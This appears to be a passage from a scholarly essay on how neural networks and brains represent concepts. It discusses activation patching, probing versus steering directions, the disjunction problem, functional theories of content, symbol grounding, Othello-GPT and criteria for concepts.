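Concept vectors change the answer, so they have some causal role. But they had very little effect on prompts without examples, and patching activations from the heads behind them into corrupted prompts did not restore the answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen a relation already in the prompt.

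Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers also patched between formats, in all six pairings. In Llama 3.1 70B, the five most effective heads always included one to four of the function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. Two of the pairings are weak evidence, because patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts barely affected the answer. But patching from French into English raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.41, so the French activations must have carried information about the relation that was useful in English. Opiełka and colleagues accept that function vectors mix abstract information with information about format, which means they differ from concept vectors in degree.

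Patching one head at a time can also miss heads with duplicate functions. Some of the same researchers later removed heads instead, in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026). Their task was to continue an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters. They ranked the heads of 17 models and removed more and more of them from the top of each ranking. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For concept-vector heads, the difference was up to 21 points, and removing them was worse than random removal in every model. So concept-vector heads contribute to performance, at least on this task, though the largest loss came only after about a fifth of all heads had been removed, which is a crude intervention.

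Similarity to a brain is a poor guide to what a network uses. Pinier and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled the brain activity of people doing the same task. Removing these brain-like heads did less damage than removing either of the other kinds. Some of them attended to the odd element out, such as the B in AAABAAA, where people also tended to look. Removing heads of this type did less damage on average than removing random heads.

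The evidence covers only a few concepts, all of them relations or patterns that a prompt illustrates with examples. It doesn't show whether a concept such as danger also has separate abstract and behaviour-driving states. Opiełka and colleagues also selected attention heads that distinguished all seven relations, so they could have missed a head that represents only antonyms.

### Decision signals in the monkey brain

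Neuroscientists have found a similar mismatch between the neurons that best predict a decision and the neurons the decision depends on. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained two monkeys to watch a moving pattern and report its direction by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from MT, a visual area that responds to motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons appear to accumulate evidence. Firing in LIP rose or fell gradually as the monkey watched, and changed faster when the motion was stronger.

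The standard measure is choice probability, or how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is uninformative. Chance is 0.5. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, so LIP looked like the better candidate for representing the decision.

Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The drug was clearly working in LIP, because it changed the monkeys' choices in another task. When they could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often.

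A later experiment complicates the case. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP as the earlier experiment did, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. The bias then faded, and in most sessions it had almost gone by 500 trials, though the neurons were still silent. In three of the monkeys, it also weakened from one session to the next. Other neurons, in LIP or elsewhere, had presumably compensated for the silenced ones.

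Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation and found none, but they may have left enough of LIP working for compensation to happen very quickly. What the monkeys lost is also unclear, because the main effect in the later experiment was a bias towards one side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that we should expect a bias if LIP accumulates evidence, since the other hemisphere's LIP was still working.

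LIP's contribution may also depend on what the animal has to decide. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes an experiment in which silencing LIP impaired monkeys' decisions about visual patterns. According to the article, the 2016 study tested only LIP's role in planning movements.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Steering research has found a related gap between directions that detect a concept and directions that make a model write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The detection score in the table is the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. The steering score combines three ratings, each from 0 to 2, that a language model gave the output for including the concept, following the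 instruction and reading fluently.

| How the direction was chosen | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Training for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

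The probe detected concepts about as well as any method but could hardly steer the model's behaviour. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how accurately they detected concepts improved detection a lot but made steering slightly worse.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this alone that the network has separate states for detecting and producing. A single representation can have different best directions for the two jobs. Suppose two units have the activations

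$$h_1 = z + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

where $z$ is 1 if a passage describes danger and 0 if it doesn't, and $n$ is how formal the passage is. If dangerous and safe passages are equally formal on average, the difference between their average activations is $(1, 0)$. But the best probe direction is $(1, -1)$, because $h_1 - h_2$ cancels out formality and gives exactly $z$.

For steering, $(1, 0)$ is better. Adding it to a safe passage's activation, $(n, n)$, gives $(n + 1, n)$, which is what an equally formal dangerous passage would produce. Moving along the probe's direction until the probe's output is 1 gives $(n + \tfrac{1}{2}, n - \tfrac{1}{2})$ instead, so any later part of the network that reads formality from the second unit will be off by a half.

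Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among passages of the same class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ points in nearly the same direction as $\Delta\mu$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction corrects more for irrelevant variation, as the probe did for formality. Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer,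 model and concept.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction in four language models perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, but that pushing activations along it barely changed behaviour and made fabrication worse. A different direction made the models refuse to answer, but it was a weak detector. A developer could use the first direction to flag likely fabrications, but would need a different one to prevent them.

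Some sparse-autoencoder features also seem specialised for either responding to the input or driving the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) worked out which words each feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the output. A feature has a high input score if the words that activate it are mostly those same words, and a high output score if amplifying it actually makes one of them likely. Features in the first half of Gemma 2's layers tended to have high input scores, features in the last third tended to have high output scores, and few features had both.

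One early feature, for example, fired on the word "primary". Turning it up far enough to have an effect just made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0, but turning it up by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. This feature may fire just before the word "hair" is about to come up, which would make it a representation of what to write next.

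Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores steer two to three times as well as the features in *AxBench*. Filtering by output score explains only part of that gain, because their unfiltered features already steered better than the *AxBench* ones. Filtering improved steering by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other.

Better detection may sometimes improve steering too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled features by matching their activity to the topic tags on forum posts, penalising both misses and false alarms. It reports that even without filtering by output score, the selected features had surprisingly strong effects on the labelled topics. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by their correlation with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

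### Which state represents the concept?

If one set of attention heads is more abstract and another affects the answer more, it isn't obvious which, if either, represents "antonym".

A strict answer is that a single state has to meet every criterion. On this view, finding that some heads are abstract and others causal doesn't establish that an abstract representation drives behaviour. But both vectors meet both criteria to some degree, so whether either counts as a representation depends on how high we set the threshold. If it is high enough to exclude both, we would have to say that Llama has no representation of antonymy, even though it gives antonyms in several formats. The jointly trained directions in *AxBench* suggest that one direction can both detect a concept and steer the model fairly well. However, Wu and colleagues trained those directions to do both, so the result doesn't show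 that models normally use them.

We could instead count both sets of heads as one distributed vehicle, since a vehicle can have several parts as long as they work together. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads might identify the relation and function-vector heads carry it out. They also suggest that the two sets might be independent, with the concept-vector heads as a backup. A researcher could test whether they work together by switching the concept-vector heads from "antonym" to "synonym" and checking whether the function-vector heads switch too. Without some test of this kind, we could always count the whole network as a distributed vehicle, because it will always contain both abstract information and causes of its behaviour.

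A more modest option is to make the claim relative to a task, as Harding does. This fits LIP, whose importance seems to vary with the kind of decision, and concept vectors, which affect prompts with competing relations far more than prompts without examples. But invariance becomes trivial if the task is defined narrowly enough, as it would for a function vector if the task were "antonyms in multiple-choice questions". A state's importance can also change within a single task. The monkeys in the 2022 experiment did the same task throughout a session but depended on LIP much more at the start than at the end.

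Even so, defining representation relative to a task seems the best choice for most experiments, provided that researchers also state the range of formats and the size of the effect. By that definition, Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors represent "antonym" across three formats, in tasks where the prompt already contains examples of antonyms. It is still unknown whether the same vectors have any effect when a model uses an antonym in ordinary writing.

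## What a state is about, and how it can be wrong

To test a state for information, abstraction or causal role, a researcher first proposes what it represents, such as "antonym" or "danger". The state can pass these tests and still fit other proposals equally well. For example, a state that tracks danger in a set of passages may also track the words frightened writers use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* gives the example of a state that might represent either cats or cat-shaped things. A theory of content tries to explain what makes one such description the right one.

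Many philosophers hold that a theory of content has to allow for mistakes. Someone who sees a cow at dusk and takes it for a horse is wrong, because their perception represents a horse and no horse is there. A footprint can't be wrong in this way. If a dog's print looks like a wolf's, only someone reading it can make a mistake. Millière and Buckner think the capacity for error is what distinguishes a representation from a mere effect or a reflex.

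### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this theory can't account for error. Suppose that a state $R$ occurs when a person sees a horse, and also when they see a cow at dusk:

1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause $R$.
3. Cows at dusk also reliably cause $R$.
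4. So $R$ represents the property of being a horse or a cow at dusk.
5. A cow at dusk has that property.
6. So when a cow at dusk causes $R$, $R$ is correct.

The same reasoning makes every mistake count as correct, because anything that regularly triggers the state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in step 4. Most reject step 1.

Measuring the correlation more precisely makes it harder to explain how $R$ could be wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 sightings, 100 are of horses, 50 are of cows at dusk, and $R$ occurs in exactly these 150. Then $R$ carries about 0.33 bits of information about whether the animal is a horse, but 0.61 bits about whether it is a horse or a cow at dusk. If we chose the content that $R$ carries the most information about, $R$ would mean "horse or cow at dusk" and would never be wrong.

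If we say a state represents only what causes it in good conditions, we would already need to know what it represents to say which conditions are good. Daylight, for example, is good for seeing horses but bad for seeing stars.

Correlation also doesn't settle which link in a causal chain the state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that a dog causes a pattern of reflected light, which causes a pattern on the retina, which causes activity in the brain. The brain state correlates with all of these. People can also think about things that don't exist, such as Santa Claus, and so can't have caused their brain activity.

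Researchers who study networks face the same problem when they interpret a feature. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published conversation about what this problem means for interpretability research, gives the example of a network with a direction for horses that sometimes activates for a cow at night. A researcher who listed everything that activates the direction would probably conclude that it has several unrelated meanings. The conversation points out that the direction might instead have one meaning and sometimes be wrong, which would produce the same list.

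Comparing networks with each other doesn't show what their states represent. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues found that as models get larger and better, the similarities among one model's activations increasingly match those among another's, even when one model processes text and the other processes images. They suggested that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. But two networks could match perfectly even if both confused cows at dusk with horses. Landau and Keren also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that chance matches become more common as models grow, and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this.

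### What a state is for

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both answered the disjunction problem by asking what a state is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood, not making noise, helped their ancestors survive. So the heart's function is to pump, and a heart that stops has failed to do what it is supposed to do. Similarly, a brain state might have the function of indicating horses, in which case it malfunctions when a cow sets it off.

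For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Millikan puts more weight on whatever uses the state. One of her examples is a beaver that splashes its tail to warn others, who then dive. The splash represents danger because diving in response to it has helped beavers survive when there was danger. Splashes could represent danger even if most were false alarms, provided the few correct ones mattered enough to survival. So on Millikan's theory, a state can represent something it correlates with poorly.

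Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a well-known objection to theories based on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy would behave just as the person does, but on these theories its brain states would represent nothing, because without a history of selection they would have no functions. Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing when it first appears, but argues that they would acquire content as it learned from feedback and settled into successful patterns of behaviour. Landau and Keren find this reply useful for networks, which learn but did not evolve.

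A state's history may also fail to pick out a single function. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. A bee makes the state misfire if its function is to indicate flies, but not if its function is to indicate small dark moving things. If nearly all the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, selection would have favoured the state under either description.

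### Dependence, success and role

Fodor's own answer, asymmetric dependence, doesn't use history. Cows at dusk set off the horse state only because they look like horses, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows at dusk would stop too. But if cows at dusk stopped setting it off, perhaps because the person got better glasses, horses would still set it off. On his account, the state represents horses because the other causes' ability to set it off depends on horses' ability to do so, and not the reverse.

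However, the same test seems to imply that the state is about the look of a horse rather than the horse itself. Horses set off the state only because of how they look. If that look had no effect, neither horses nor cows at dusk would set it off. A defender of Fodor could reply that horses have many looks and that no single one is necessary. But then something has to unite these looks. The obvious candidate is that the person takes them all as signs of a horse, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

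Shea's theory combines functions with relations between internal states and the world. A system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome because learning or selection has stabilised that behaviour. For example, a squirrel might reach a bird feeder from many starting points. A state inside the squirrel represents whatever it must be related to for us to explain the squirrel's success. This relation may be a correlation, as when a neuron fires whenever the feeder is to the left. It may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between things in the world, as distances on a map match distances between streets.

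Structural correspondence is too easy to find to settle by itself what a state represents. We can pair any 50 activations with any 50 cities, and if we can choose any relation between the activations, one will match the distances between the cities. Shea therefore requires the system to use the correspondence. The squirrel's internal map represents the garden because the squirrel takes routes that are shorter on the map. On this theory, what a state represents still depends on the system's task. If the feeder always contains seeds, it is hard to say whether the squirrel's task is to reach the feeder or the seeds, so it is unclear which one its goal state represents.

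Conceptual role theories instead define a state's content by its relations to other states. A state represents horses if it leads to states for "animal" and "has hooves", and if "foal" and "saddle" lead to it. Millière and Buckner list several problems. If content depends on every such relation, any change of mind changes the content of every thought. It is also hard to derive what would make a thought true from its relations to other thoughts. Ned Block, who developed one version of the theory, questioned whether conceptual role is content or only helps determine it. Error is also hard to explain. If a person regularly moves from "brown shape in a dark field" to "horse", that move is part of the state's role, and the disjunction problem returns.

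A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests a more practical test based on what the observer predicts next. If the observer expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, the state was wrong. If the observer gives equal odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches, then "horse or cow at night" is probably the right description of the state. Researchers can run something like this test on a network by looking at what the state leads to. But the test explains the error in one state by the error in another state, the prediction, so it assumes that predictions already have content. In a language model, the final prediction is about the next token, and whether it was right is a simple fact.

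### Is next-token prediction the only function?

Training seems to give networks functions much as selection gives functions to organs. An optimiser changes the weights because the change reduces error on some task, which may explain why a network has a particular state. Harding observes that tasks are easier to specify for networks than for animals, because developers write down the objective. Researchers could therefore look at what training rewarded as well as what a state now responds to.

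But suppose a model is processing a page from a flat-Earth forum and gives a high probability to "flat" after "The Earth is". This is a good prediction, so if every state in the model has the function of predicting the next token, no state that contributed to it has malfunctioned. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this as a reason to doubt that a model's false sentences are errors by the model's own standard. After all, when an encyclopedia contains a false sentence, the mistake belongs to its authors or readers.

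The objection goes too far if it denies that a network's parts can have functions of their own. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it doesn't follow that the heart's function is to reproduce. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that language models do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that they were trained to predict tokens. A model can predict the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are" by tracking whether the subject is plural. A state that tracks this has helped the model predict by being right about the subject. If it marks "keys" as singular, it is wrong, even if the model produces "are" for some other reason.

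Next-token training can plausibly give a state the function of representing a property of the text. It is harder to establish that a state has a function involving the world beyond the text. Accurate text is common, so a state that tracked which city is the capital of France would help with prediction. But where what people write differs from the truth, as when they often repeat a myth, next-token training favours predicting what they write.

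The flat-Earth example also shows that a model can produce a false output without having a false representation. It might correctly represent both the shape of the Earth and the opinion of the forum's members, but use only their opinion to predict their next word. Researchers therefore have to examine the state itself to find a misrepresentation.

Post-training may add functions that next-token prediction lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning on human feedback can give a model's states the right kind of connection to the world. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, people rank a model's answers partly by accuracy, and fine-tuning then selects internal states for their contribution to accurate answers. A state that helps the model say something false therefore fails by the standard used in training.

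People can reward only what seems accurate to them, so a confident falsehood that no rater notices earns the same reward as a truth. The function could therefore be to produce accurate answers or to produce answers that raters find accurate, since training has favoured both wherever the raters were right. The same ambiguity arises between flies and small dark moving things. Rewards that depend on whether a program runs would reduce this ambiguity, but only for contents to do with programs.

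There may also be no single answer to which stage of training matters. Harding points out that pre-training and fine-tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether a model's learning from examples in a prompt also gives its states functions. A state could form because it helped predict text, then persist because it helped satisfy raters. In that case, it seems best to say which task a claim about the state's content concerns.

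### Correcting "waltzes"

Once researchers have chosen a task, they can test for misrepresentation. In Harding's invented case, BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because an internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb.

Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from having no representation at all. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT would have no representation of them that could be wrong. In a misrepresentation, the activations generally carry that information, but on this input the rest of the network uses the activation as if the word were a verb.

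Her "correct" intervention tests this by moving the activation towards the truth. Let $p_Z(s)$ be the true probabilities of the labels for an input $s$. Here "noun" has a probability of 1. An edit $a$ counts as a correction if, for every successful probe $g_Z$ that plausibly stands in for how the rest of the network reads parts of speech,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

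The edit must also leave the readings of other properties nearly unchanged, as in her test for use. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 before the edit, the distance from the truth is $-\log_2 0.1$, or about 3.3 bits. If the edit raises the probability to 0.7, the distance falls to about 0.5 bits, so this probe's reading has moved in the right direction.

By Harding's definition, the state misrepresents the part of speech if and only if the correction improves the output, which here means that BERT assigns a higher probability to "grammatical". If the probe had already classified the word as a noun before the edit, the suspicion would be wrong, at least for that layer. If the probe had classified it as a verb but the correction made no difference, something else would have caused BERT's judgment.

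The edit might also work for the wrong reason, by making BERT more likely to classify any sentence as grammatical. A useful control would be "She waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb. Pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT less likely to classify this sentence as grammatical. If the edit made both sentences more likely to be classified as grammatical, it would have changed BERT's general threshold for grammaticality rather than whether BERT treats the word as a noun or a verb.

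To explain a network's error, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the state had represented the input correctly. Ordinary activation patching is less suitable for this, because it shows what would have happened if the state had been the one produced by a different input.

Harding's definition leaves out errors that don't affect the model's performance on its task. If a state wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb while the model is counting the words in the sentence, correcting the state wouldn't improve the count, so by this definition the state has not misrepresented anything. This seems odd, since a person can be wrong about something that makes no difference to what they are doing. The definition works better as a test for errors that explain a failure on a task than as an account of error in general.

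Showing that a state is wrong also requires a correct answer from somewhere else. Millière and Buckner stress that probes and interventions can't by themselves establish that a state has a standard of correctness. For parts of speech, the linguists who label the data supply the standard. For the horse state, the standard depends on the task. If the task is to count horses, moving the state away from "horse" when the animal is a cow at dusk would improve the output. If the task is to warn drivers about large animals on the road, the change wouldn't improve the output, and the experiment wouldn't show that the state had been wrong.

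### Should the possibility of error be a criterion?

Yetman leaves misrepresentation off his list of criteria because he doubts Harding and Shea's view that it explains failure. Even an accurate map of Toronto leads to reliable failure if its owner always aligns the compass rose the wrong way round. If having a map required success, this owner would have no map, which is plainly false.

A map could show the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who used only highways would do as well with it as with a perfect map. A system's success therefore depends on how it uses a representation and for what, as well as on the representation's accuracy. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state but can't be false, since nobody can know something that isn't so.

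These examples count against using accuracy alone to explain success, but they are weaker evidence against requiring that a representation can be wrong. We can call the second map mostly wrong only because its lines stand for particular streets and could have matched them. Similarly, a person who knows that it is raining has a state of a kind that can be false, and it counts as knowledge partly because it is true in this case.

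Yetman's own conditions also seem insufficient to determine which content a state has. A state could carry information about horses and also about horses-or-cows-at-dusk, and it could guide behaviour that is robustly related to both. This is not a flaw in his argument that language models represent something, because he takes no position on what they represent. But anyone who claims that a feature stands for danger has to say what would make it wrong. The possibility of error is perhaps more a constraint on the answer than another experiment to run. If a proposed content makes a state correct on every input that activates it, the proposal is probably just a description of those inputs.

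### Text or world?

Even if there is a standard by which a state in a language model can be wrong, the state might represent only text. Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about older AI systems. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They can look up one string of characters and find others, but they never learn what any of them refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a neural network's vectors could be about things in the world if the network has only ever received text, which they call the vector grounding problem.

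Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts to answer in place of one of the people. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

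The example shows that an octopus with a limited sample of messages would fail in a new situation. It shows less clearly that more text could never help, since people have written a great deal about bears and models now answer many questions of this kind. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that good answers don't show that the words refer to anything. This seems right, but it implies that the octopus's failure wasn't evidence about reference either.

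Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the connection to the world can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned the word from others, who may also have learned it from others. A language model adds another link to this chain, because its training text comes from people with experience of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that adding images or a body would automatically connect a model's states to the world. A model could be trained on recordings of everything that many people see, hear and do over their lives, learning to predict the next moment of each recording. Its states would connect sights with sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would only have learned to continue recordings of other people's contact with the world.

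Indirect causal connections can explain how a word refers to uranium, but they explain less about what an internal state is about. Names for uranium, beliefs about it, and states that track how often chemists use commas all have causal histories that lead back to uranium. This causal history needs to be combined with a function, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies on the post-training history of models. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without any such grounding, in which case reference would explain nothing about what they do.

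In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether meaning needs reference at all. They defend a conceptual role theory, in which meaning comes from the relations between a system's internal states. Their example, as reported by Millière and Buckner, is a perpetual motion machine, which people can think about although none exists. They conclude that a model's architecture, training data or objective can't settle whether it has meanings, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to connect the two approaches by suggesting that people's use of words to refer leaves patterns in language, and that training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model.

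### Colours and board positions

Colour is a good test case because relations between colours are easy to measure. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. They then gave it codes from a different part of the spectrum to name. According to Yetman, the right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. When the researchers paired codes and names at random, the figure was 13%.

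The model might have memorised pairs of codes and names from its training data, so the researchers also rotated the colour space, which gave every name a new code but preserved the relations between colours. The model did about as well as before, at 36%. Yetman concludes that it had probably learned the structure of colour space. The experiment tested only the model's answers, so it didn't identify which internal state was responsible. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study of internal states in which Abdou and colleagues found that the relations between models' representations of colour words resembled those in a colour space based on human perception.

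Text alone could explain how such structure arises, since people may mention red with orange more often than with green. This doesn't mean the resulting states represent only patterns of words. But the rotated condition suggests that structure isn't enough to determine what they represent. Rotation preserved the relations between colours, and the model handled the original and rotated versions equally well. If a state's content depended only on those relations, nothing would make the state for "red" represent red instead of the colour that took its place.

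The board game Othello offers better evidence of how a network uses such a structure. At its best, Othello-GPT chose legal moves 99.99% of the time. When Kenneth Li and colleagues then trained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full range, which a table of memorised sequences could not do. Steering experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also uses its record of the board.

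The "board" that Othello-GPT's state tracks could be either the physical board or the board described by the transcript. In ordinary games, the sequence of moves completely determines the position, so a state that tracks one also tracks the other. The two would differ if a player moved to one square and the transcript recorded another. The network's state would then follow the transcript, making it wrong about the physical board but right about the described game. Since Othello-GPT learned only to continue transcripts, the described game seems to be the better candidate for what its state represents.

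Later work raised doubts about how complete this internal board is. Millière and Buckner cite evidence from 2024 that Othello-GPT combines many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of following one consistent procedure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what networks carry over to new tasks by training them further on small sets of new problems and checking which situations they treated alike. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different positions alike when both allowed the same next moves. In another test, a network that had learned to predict planets' orbits did not apply Newton's law of gravitation when the researchers trained it to predict forces.

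These were specialised networks, so the results don't show what a large language model represents, but they matter for how we describe errors. A network that Vafa and colleagues trained to reconstruct Othello boards could get some squares wrong and still produce a board with exactly the right legal moves. Its states were wrong about those squares if they represent the whole board, but contained no error if they represent only which moves are legal.

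## What makes a representation a concept

Shea gives the example of English speakers, who hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds. The brain state that represents /r/ in a listener could meet every criterion discussed so far. It would occur when someone said "rock" or "carrot", stay much the same for high and low voices, affect which word the listener recognised, and be wrong if the speaker had said "lock". But most listeners never think about /r/, so they don't have a concept of it. A linguist who wonders which languages have an /r/ has the concept, but she could hear the difference between "rock" and "lock" long before she studied linguistics.

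A concept has to be more than a representation. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed that it must combine freely with other concepts, that the thinker must be able to use it in deliberate thought, or that the thinker must draw certain inferences from it. Each requirement risks excluding young children, and animals that seem to have concepts.

### Combining concepts freely

Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in 1982. In Shea's example, someone who has concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think that Anji loves Bryce, and can therefore also think that Bryce loves Anji. They can have the same thought about any other two people they have concepts of. If a thinker has concepts of $n$ individuals and $m$ relations between two individuals, the constraint requires that they be able to have all

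$$m \times n^2$$

thoughts of the form "$a$ stands in relation $R$ to $b$". With ten people and five relations, that makes 500 thoughts from only 15 concepts. Learning about an eleventh person makes another 105 thoughts possible.

The thinker doesn't have to believe these thoughts or ever think them, but the ability to think them has to come from having the concepts. Someone who had to learn each of the 500 thoughts separately wouldn't satisfy the constraint, even after learning them all.

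The listener's representation of /r/ fails this test. It combines with representations of other sounds to form words, but it doesn't combine with the concept of Bryce to produce the thought that Bryce can't pronounce /r/.

Animals are harder to classify. A monkey might keep track of which members of its troop outrank which. It can represent any pair in either order, but uses this information only to decide whom to avoid. It also represents fruit as ripe or unripe, but only to decide what to eat. Its representations of rank combine freely with its representations of other monkeys, but nothing combines across the two systems. Most versions of the constraint cover only suitable combinations, so they don't require anyone to be able to think that Bryce is a prime number. If "suitable" means "within the same system", the monkey meets the constraint, but so does the listener's representation of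 /r/. If it means any combination that makes sense, the monkey doesn't meet it, and perhaps no other animal does either.

Researchers who study animals often avoid this problem by asking only how an animal's responses generalise. According to Shea, only some of these researchers also require a concept to involve processing that goes beyond perception. The honeybees that learned to choose the matching arm of a maze transferred the rule from one sense to another, which is more than the listener's representation of /r/ allows. But the maze tested only one use of sameness, so it's unclear whether the bees could combine their representation of sameness with any others they have.

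Young children may also fail a strict version of the constraint. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, note that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that this ability seems to change a lot between infancy and preschool. A toddler who can think that the dog is gone, but not yet that the dog wants milk, still seems to have a concept of a dog. It seems better to treat recombination as a matter of degree and to describe the range of combinations a particular thinker can manage.

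The constraint also applies to concepts, not to the information stored with them. People think of a typical pet as something like a cat or a dog, and a typical fish as something like a salmon or a trout. But they think of a typical pet fish as something like a goldfish, which they couldn't have worked out by combining the other two. Psychologists still disagree about how people arrive at the goldfish. So if a network's activation for "pet fish" isn't the sum of its activations for "pet" and "fish", that is weak evidence against recombination, because people's conceptions don't combine by simple addition either.

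### Deliberate thought and inference

Shea defines concepts as the recombinable elements of conscious, deliberate thoughts, such as the thought that birds fly. This rules out the listener's representation of /r/ because the listener can't use it to think about anything. A representation used as a concept in deliberate thought can also have other uses, for example in long-term memory or in labelling places on a mental map. Shea leaves open whether concepts occur in unconscious processing.

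Many animals and very young children may not deliberate at all, and it would be strange to have to decide whether they are conscious before deciding whether they have concepts. Psychology and philosophy usually use a weaker requirement, which Shea reports as the requirement that a concept be of a type that can figure in cognition, meaning conscious deliberation only for creatures capable of it. This seems more reasonable, but it relies on a distinction between perception and cognition. If an ape looks at a nut, walks to another room to fetch a stone, and comes back to crack the nut, something about the nut must have guided its behaviour while the nut was out of sight. That looks like cognition, but it's less clear whether the same is true of an insect that flies home by a remembered route.

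On the third proposal, having a concept means having the right dispositions to make inferences. For example, someone who thinks that an animal is a whale may be disposed to conclude that it is a mammal. Shea distinguishes this from merely having access to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Susan Carey's research on children suggests which dispositions might matter. To grasp division properly, a child has to understand that repeatedly dividing a quantity makes it smaller but never reduces it to zero. Children acquire a few such principles together, and these explain many of their other inferences.

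But if those principles are necessary for having the concept, then a child who thinks that repeated halving eventually leaves nothing isn't thinking about division at all, and so can't have a false belief about it. This conflicts with the arthritis example, in which the patient has a false belief about arthritis but still has the concept. A supporter of the inferential view could reply that some inferences matter more than others, and that believing in arthritis of the thigh is a less serious mistake than misunderstanding what division does. That may be right, but the supporter then has to say which inferences are essential, and there is no obvious way to do this for a concept like danger.

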